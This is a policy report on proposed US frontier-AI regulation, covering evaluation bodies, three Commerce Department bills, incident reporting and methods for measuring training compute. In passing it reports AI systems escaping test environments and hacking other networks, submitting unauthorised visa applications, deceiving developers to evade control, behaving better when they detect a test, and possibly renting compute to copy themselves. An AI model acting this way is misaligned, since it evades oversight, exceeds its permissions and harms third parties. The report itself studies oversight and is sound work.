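Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid the agencies to rate them. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view, so a strict agency risked losing the work. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many bonds that later collapsed.

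The comparison with FINRA partly holds. In the second stage of Hassabis's plan, every developer would have to use the same body, so none could take its model to a more lenient one. But FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, and a single brokerage supplies only a tiny part of its income. An AI body would depend on about a dozen firms, and mostly on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it would have more reason to avoid displeasing any of those three.

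The voluntary first stage would be riskier, since a developer that disliked its results could stop sending both models and money. The accord's auditors resemble the rating agencies most closely, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill covered in the next section, would rely on licensed auditors, and licensing could at least keep out unqualified ones.

The evidence here comes from finance, and nobody has shown that an industry-funded AI evaluator would be lenient. FINRA's example suggests that an industry-funded body can impose real penalties if a public regulator stands behind them. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) similarly argues from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

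A public majority on the board would help, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would therefore divide the work among separate institutions:

- Money from outside the industry would pay for the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
- Companies would pay for shared testing tools, for instance through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that makes AI benchmarks.
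- Public-interest institutions would run the tests. RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, might do so with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

This division would stop companies from paying for the standards they have to meet. Hassabis's plan would not. Under his plan, the laboratories would help develop the first tests, and he expects the body to write its own secret tests only later. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the outside money. The government is the obvious source, but one attraction of the FINRA model is that its budget does not depend on Congress.

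### Secrets, allies and staff

An AI evaluation, unlike a FINRA inspection of a broker, could produce a working method for attacking a power grid, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The body would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence about threats but not write the tests. The body would publish general ratings, give the developer confidential findings and classify the details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels of disclosure set before the first alarming result, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

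Foreign governments might not trust an American body that American companies paid for, and a developer that passed its tests would still have duties to the European AI Office. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting money for tests of matters such as privacy, which worry the public more than they worry security agencies. That remedy conflicts with the previous one, since the body would be least able to share its most important findings with its foreign members.

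The fourth problem is securing access to models and recruiting talent. Nguyen and colleagues would combine access and funding in agreements lasting several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreements would cover unreleased models that the company uses internally. Companies would also lend specialists to build the shared tools, and scholarships in return for service would bring new people into evaluation. Conflict-of-interest rules would discourage evaluators from treating the job as a step towards one at a laboratory. An industry-funded body would have an advantage over the European AI Office in hiring, because it could pay salaries above the civil service scale.

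### What 30 days of testing can find

A month is long enough for useful tests. Britain's institute issued its warning about Claude Mythos in only a week, and the US review of GPT-5.6 took about two weeks. Testers can check whether a model finds software flaws, gives dangerous biological advice or evades its safeguards, and the company can then fix problems before customers have the model. Testing is most valuable for a model whose parameters the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

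Hassabis's framework would cover frontier models from any country, but an American body would have less control over foreign models with published parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its powerful Kimi K3 model on the day that Bloomberg reported the Treasury plan. The American body could perhaps stop cloud companies in the United States from offering such a model, but it could not stop people from downloading published parameters elsewhere.

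The fifth problem Nguyen and colleagues raise is measurement, which limits every review of this kind. Benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the top, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use.

A pass covers a model as it was during the review, but the developer may later update it or connect it to new tools, and users may find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. Hassabis would have developers work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release. Nguyen and colleagues go further and would certify a company's methods and continuous monitoring. They warn that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

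The largest gap in Hassabis's framework is the period before the review starts. The framework would not require a review while a developer uses a new model inside the company, even if that lasts for months or the model is never released. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A 30-day review of a finished product would not have covered either test while it was running.

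Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access to internal models. This would let evaluators examine models earlier, but they would still need to know that a model existed. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force has cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory incident reports. With these reports, the government would learn about an accident inside a company after it had happened.

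## Three bills for a regulator in the US Commerce Department

An industry-funded body would still need an act of Congress before it could compel any developer to submit a model. Three proposals in Congress at the start of December 2026 would create a government office with that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is behind the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing it.

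Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Commerce is an obvious place for the office. The department already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing institute, and the bureau that runs export controls. An earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, from the 2023–2024 Congress, would also have put its office there. Placing the office in Commerce also avoids the constitutional doubt that Sunstein raised about commissions whose members the president can't dismiss. But a president who dislikes the law could leave the office idle, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary.

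### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, released on 4 June 2026. The draft had 269 pages, divided among frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The draft would also have set aside, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models.

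The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that Obernolte said he and Trahan had published the draft to hear from experts and the public before introducing legislation.

A bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split most of it into 11 smaller bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and introduced the rules for frontier models separately on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

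The June draft would have required audits every six months by organisations that IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as licensed by states. The July bill, seven weeks later, requires yearly audits and a federal licence for the organisations that judge the very largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June list of reportable incidents left out a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The July list includes it. The July bill also narrowed the definition of catastrophe by requiring the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, as the state laws do.

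### Who the July bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so the law would apply to the company before the model exists.

The heavier duties depend on money as well as compute, and the bill measures both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

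| Category | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework and a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier of whether the framework is good enough |

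A company has to pass both tests in a row to fall into that category. A laboratory that raises $6 billion from investors, spends $4 billion on training and sells almost nothing would escape the framework and the audit because its revenue is below $50 million, however capable its model. Some well-funded laboratories do postpone selling products, and a model may be most dangerous before anyone can buy it. The sponsors wanted to protect small companies, which the spending test alone would have done. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praised the bill in a statement for sparing "smaller innovators" needless paperwork.

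### The under secretary and the verifiers

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), this officer would write the rules, register developers, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the verifiers. Rules on safety frameworks and verifiers would be due within 180 days of enactment. Developers would have at least a year before their first framework and audit.

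The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. Critics wanted a more firmly established institution, as shown by the title of another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

The independent verification organisations are the bill's main novelty. An applicant must submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it will make developers correct faults, how it will keep up with the technology, and who will do the work. The under secretary may license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise on these decisions.

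Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence, or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. The verifier also loses its licence if models it has passed turn out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule answers part of the objection drawn from the credit-rating agencies, because a lenient verifier would risk its licence, though only after the failure had come to light.

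The verifier's standard is looser than it sounds. The bill asks for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage:

0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

A successful model earns far more than $10 million, so a verifier who made only this calculation would approve it. Deaths count as well as money, and a careful verifier would allow for error in the 1% figure. Even so, the definition encourages verifiers to weigh benefits that are easy to estimate against a risk that is largely a guess.

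### Incident reports and emergency orders

Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of a model's parameters or unauthorised access to them, harm from an actual catastrophe, loss of control over the model, and deception by the model that gets around the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception would count only if it happened outside tests designed to provoke it. Loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's present rule. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports.

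The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or by evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A company that doesn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

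Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues describe it as still the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. A developer would decide which AI abilities are too dangerous and what to do about them, and outsiders would judge the result. Obernolte has not put his name to the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

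Schiff's bill, introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system for the most advanced models. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act, but developers would need approval before releasing them.

Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models out of use, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, both without a statute written for the purpose. A licensing law would give the same power a firmer legal basis and give companies published criteria to meet.

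In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas, and that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

### Evaluators inside the company: the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, would become a regulator with binding powers.

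The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to contain their tests. The sponsors have in mind events like the break-in at Hugging Face. At present, someone whose network an AI agent has broken into would normally have to rely on older law, for instance by proving that the developer was careless.

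The most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and keep to them. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Both provisions address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and progress may become too fast for the people in charge to keep up. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

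A limit on inputs would be easier to apply than a limit on capabilities, because compute can be counted. CAISI could, for example, limit a company to twice the training compute of its previous model. Capabilities are much harder to measure on a single scale, since a model can improve sharply at hacking and hardly at all at writing. A company might also exceed a limit on capabilities accidentally, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

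The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the embedded evaluators would arrive around September 2028. Hashim calls the delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would first have to write standards and hire people able to judge a frontier model, and the European AI Office's experience shows how slowly that goes. The FRONTIER Act's timetable for frameworks and audits is only about six months shorter.

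| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers that earn and spend the most | Release of one of the most advanced models | Internal use or release of a frontier model |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
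| Reports | Registration, critical safety incidents, verifiers' assessments | Verifiers' findings on the model | Safety frameworks, incident reports, evaluators' own results |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order to suspend or restrict development or deployment | Refusal of approval | Blocked release, emergency halt, limits on growth |
| What a company in breach risks | Civil or criminal penalties | Permission to release the model | Civil penalties and damages to third parties |
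| Stage in early December 2026 | July bill in committee, revised version outlined | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Not yet introduced |

### One failed test under each bill

Suppose Pellworth, an invented company in Seattle with $9 billion of revenue and $15 billion of AI spending over three years, is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Eight weeks into the run, its engineers test an unfinished version on a sealed copy of an electricity company's network. The model finds a previously unknown software flaw and takes over the circuit breakers without human help. Under Pellworth's own framework, a model with this ability needs safeguards the company has not yet built. Assume whichever bill is under discussion has been in force for several years.

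**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the failure is probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and it did only what the test required. Pellworth would therefore have no duty to send an incident report. The under secretary would find out when the licensed verifier next assessed the company and reported the fault, which could be months later.

Pellworth would therefore be the first to decide whether to stop. The commerce secretary could order a halt only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, and Pellworth would argue that a model in a sealed laboratory poses none. That argument would weaken if the company connected the model to the internet, and fail if it planned a release without the safeguards. If the model had instead escaped from the test network, Pellworth would have to report that it had lost control of it.

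**Under the MONITOR Act**, the failure would be discovered at the latest when Pellworth applied for approval to release the model, because the verifier would run its own tests. The regulator could refuse approval until the safeguards worked, and Pellworth could not sell the model in the meantime. But Pellworth could run the unfinished model on its own machines for months before it had to apply.

**Under the SAFE AI Act**, a government evaluator on site could learn of the result within days. Pellworth could not use the model internally until the evaluators had tested it. The commerce secretary could block the release or issue an emergency order, and CAISI could tell Pellworth to slow the growth of its next model. If Pellworth used the model anyway and it broke into a real electricity company unprompted, the victim could sue for the damage.

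Pellworth could appeal in much the same way under all three bills. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets a company ask a federal court to set aside a final decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute. H.R. 9925 makes the new office's rule-making subject to that law, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process". A judge could suspend an emergency order while the case was pending.

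An appeal against a refused licence would be less useful, because a court that found the refusal unlawful would normally send the application back to the regulator rather than approve the model, and a frontier model could be out of date by then. The MONITOR Act would therefore leave a company with the weakest practical remedy, which is a good reason for any licensing law to set deadlines for the regulator.

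### Federal and state law

The longest dispute has been over pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a national standard have since been looking for a narrower ban.

The June draft would have suspended state laws on how companies build AI models. The suspension would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on the use of AI would have stayed in force, as would general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office told Saxena that the suspension would reach a California law on summaries of training data and parts of another California law on watermarks. The federal rules would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

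Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress had to choose a clear national framework. But Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators from 42 states had warned in a letter that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack other state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

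Section 9(b) of the July bill was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas that matter most for frontier models: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws, their rules for companies and people that use AI, their protections for children and their control over their own purchasing.

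Trahan's November outline reversed the clause. Under what she calls "floor preemption", the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive but California's general 15-day limit would not.

Many comparisons would be harder. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. If a state allowed 15 days for reports but required them for many more kinds of incident, a court could reasonably rule either way. Companies would sue over that question for years unless the final text named someone to decide it.

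### Industry's objections

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national rulebook. Its head, Matt Schruers, told a conference on 1 December that pre-emption was not an end in itself and that the question was "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his argument that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most.

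CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, whereas the FRONTIER Act concerns the few companies that train models above 10^26 operations, so very little of the $600 billion could depend on the Act.

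The worry about inconsistency is fair even for large companies, since a federal floor still allows up to fifty sets of stricter state rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied at the same conference that Congress could match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor, sees the states' freedom to set stricter rules as a merit and said the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

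Jacobs responds to the broader preference for voluntary measures in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). "No industry gets to police itself," she says, citing models that broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. Her reply is strong because the companies disclosed those incidents themselves, and no federal law required them to.

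### The Trump administration's objections

President Trump has encouraged the AI industry to police itself and resists anything that might slow it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). When several AI executives called for slower development in September, he asked when leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said AI legislation could not be rushed.

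The White House has opposed binding rules in the states too. In February it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The bill had passed a Utah House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the state Senate.

Trump suspects that the companies want rules that would suit them, and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October gave that suspicion some support. But the administration weakened its own case against legislation in June, when it stopped one company's models and held back another's without a published standard. A company had more to fear from that than from a statute it could read in advance.

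### Safety advocates' objections

Most safety advocates want federal rules but have disagreed with the sponsors about the terms. On the day the June draft appeared, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it preempted so much state law. Trahan's November revision concedes that the draft preempted too much.

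The July bill's thresholds can still be criticized because the under secretary could raise the 10^26 limit and the financial limits but never lower them. Yet the U.S. House text requires the officer to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2029 could well be more dangerous than one trained with 10^26 in 2026, but the officer would have no power to include it.

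Others doubt that private verifiers can do the job, but Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He argued that perfect rules fixed in law would not keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would. Competition helps if verifiers compete to find more faults, but does harm if they compete for customers who want a quick pass, as the rating agencies did. Preventing that would require a credible threat of losing the licence.

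Some critics reject this type of regulation altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban the development of "artificial superintelligence", which they define as systems able to match or exceed human cognitive performance. A ban would avoid the need to judge each model, but their definition would be very hard to apply because today's models already exceed most people at many mental tasks and fail at others.

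### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, *Politico* published a leaked copy of Anthropic's own bill, which the company was circulating among lawmakers. The bill would have limited government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The threshold for action was 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect have become the only agency able to stop a model.

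Critics' charge that the company was deciding how many deaths were acceptable is weaker than it looks. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers for its emergency orders, and California's law uses them to define a catastrophe. The numbers set how large a danger must be for officials to act, which they can do before anyone dies.

The more serious complaint is that the draft would have taken away existing powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market. For example, officials would probably have struggled to justify the June export-control letter under a test of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic had received that letter and stood to gain from a stricter test.

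The company's public position moved some way in the following weeks. On 30 November its head, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that resembles the SAFE AI Act more than the October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its proposals, which include:

- compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
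- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access"
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor

Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better."

### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills has had a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the July FRONTIER Act after 23 July, when the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. Beyer says he and his colleagues are asking experts for comments on the SAFE AI Act and consulting the committees that would handle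 it.

These bills also compete with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass before the year ends. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post in November. His bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in, which came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

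Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to hold hearings and pass a bill through the House, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican votes.

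Trump could veto a bill that Congress passed. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks there are not quite enough votes yet. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised bill have none.

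## How a regulator can monitor training runs

The FRONTIER Act would apply to a company from the day it starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations. EU law requires developers to give notice earlier, as soon as they know that a run will pass 10^25. Officials can enforce such rules only if they can work out the size of a run without relying on the developer's word.

### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

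An official who knows the design of the model can start there. Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computation for each token goes through the model twice. On the way forward the model predicts the next token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. On the way back the training algorithm works out how to correct each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

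training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer plans a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nine times the EU threshold and just below California's. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can calculate the result in advance.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. If this model used a tenth of them, the true figure would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, under the EU threshold, and an official who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate it tenfold. The formula also covers only the main run, so it leaves out failed attempts, the computing used to generate artificial training data, and the reinforcement learning that usually follows, in which the model practises tasks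 and the algorithm strengthens whatever worked.

The other calculation starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a run actually achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. For 50,000 chips at 40%:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

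At that rate the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in just under 6 days and 10^26 in about 58.

An official can do this calculation without knowing anything about the model, but it can't distinguish one large training run from dozens of small experiments or from serving a chatbot to customers. Utilisation is also hard to check from outside, and at 30% the same run would take 77 days rather than 58. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips, each about a third as fast as an H100, for 90 to 100 days. At top speed, those chips would have done nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 30%.

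The calculations are most useful together. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which should keep the 50,000 chips busy for about 52 days. If the operator's records show 90 busy days, the chips did nearly 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, over 6 × 10^25 more than the developer declared. The developer may have abandoned a run and started again. If it instead kept training the same model, that model is over California's threshold.

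### What developers declare

Developers are the easiest source of these numbers, but also the weakest. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments heard about new frontier models from public announcements or from companies that chose to tell them early. A compulsory notice gives officials the run's planned size, its start date and a contact. The EU requires such a notice. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised it.

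A regulator cannot tell from a notice alone whether it is true, so a notice's reliability depends largely on how much the company fears the penalty for lying. The same applies to public announcements. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the real one. But it accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

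Along with notice of a planned run, Belfield would ask the developer to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Regulators might eventually approve runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

A notice reveals how efficient a company's methods are, because the compute figure can be compared with the finished model's abilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in December that publishing the company's figures had a competitive downside, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The downside is smaller if the company tells only a regulator, provided the regulator can keep the figures secret.

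A registry puts such declarations in one place and one format. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one modelled partly on the EU's chemicals register, which covers substances that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Each entry would give the model's size, the compute for its main and later training, the origin of its data, its hardware and security, and its test results. Developers would review their entries twice a year. An official could then compare companies. If one reports a tenth of the compute that its rivals needed for a model of similar ability, the regulator should want to know whether it found a better method or filed a false figure.

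McKernon and colleagues would fine companies a share of their turnover for failing to register their models. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered before using it, so a developer that failed to register one would lose sales. But developers would register a model before releasing it, not before training it, so the register would miss models used only internally. Because the database would hold much of the information the industry most wants to hide, the proposal would keep it confidential and have the government run it with little outsourcing.

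No law in force creates a register quite like this. The EU's public list of models with systemic risk is roughly similar, while China's filing system registers services and does not record training compute. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to register with the Commerce Department.

### Cloud companies' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep billing records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules like those that make banks identify their clients. Cloud companies would verify who their largest customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would be billed as about 70 million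 chip-hours.

A cloud company has less reason than the developer to understate how much computing power a training run uses, so its report is better evidence, though several large cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve. A cloud company can also cut a customer off in the middle of a run, whereas a government can't recall a chip after allowing its export. Egan and Heim add that an AI system trying to rent computers to copy itself would first have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

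A developer could divide a run among several providers so that its use of each stayed below the threshold. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate against this, and ask the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking antitrust law. Developers that own their data centres, such as Google, are a larger gap, because no outside provider keeps records of their use. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep the same records about themselves, but those records would be no more independent than a developer's own notice.

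The scheme reveals little new about developers, since the cloud company already knows how much computing each customer uses. The government would learn the names of the biggest customers. The 2023 American order called for a version that covered only foreign customers, but Trump revoked the order. None of the three bills in Congress relies on cloud companies' reports.

### Data-centre audits and checks on chips

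An auditor could avoid relying on self-reporting by checking the chips directly. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, detailed but anonymised reports of how the operators use their chips, and verify the reports by testing chips at random. The test, which Belfield takes from a 2023 proposal by Shavit, is to send a chip a cryptographic challenge. If the chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run.

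An auditor needs few random tests to detect secret use of chips. If a company secretly uses 50,000 of its million chips, or one in twenty, the chance that 90 random tests miss all of them is 0.95^90, or about 1%. But a chip serving customers would also fail the test, and the test is designed not to reveal what the chip is computing. A failed test therefore suggests secret use only when the operator has reported that the chip was idle. Inspectors would also have to visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the usage reports match what they find.

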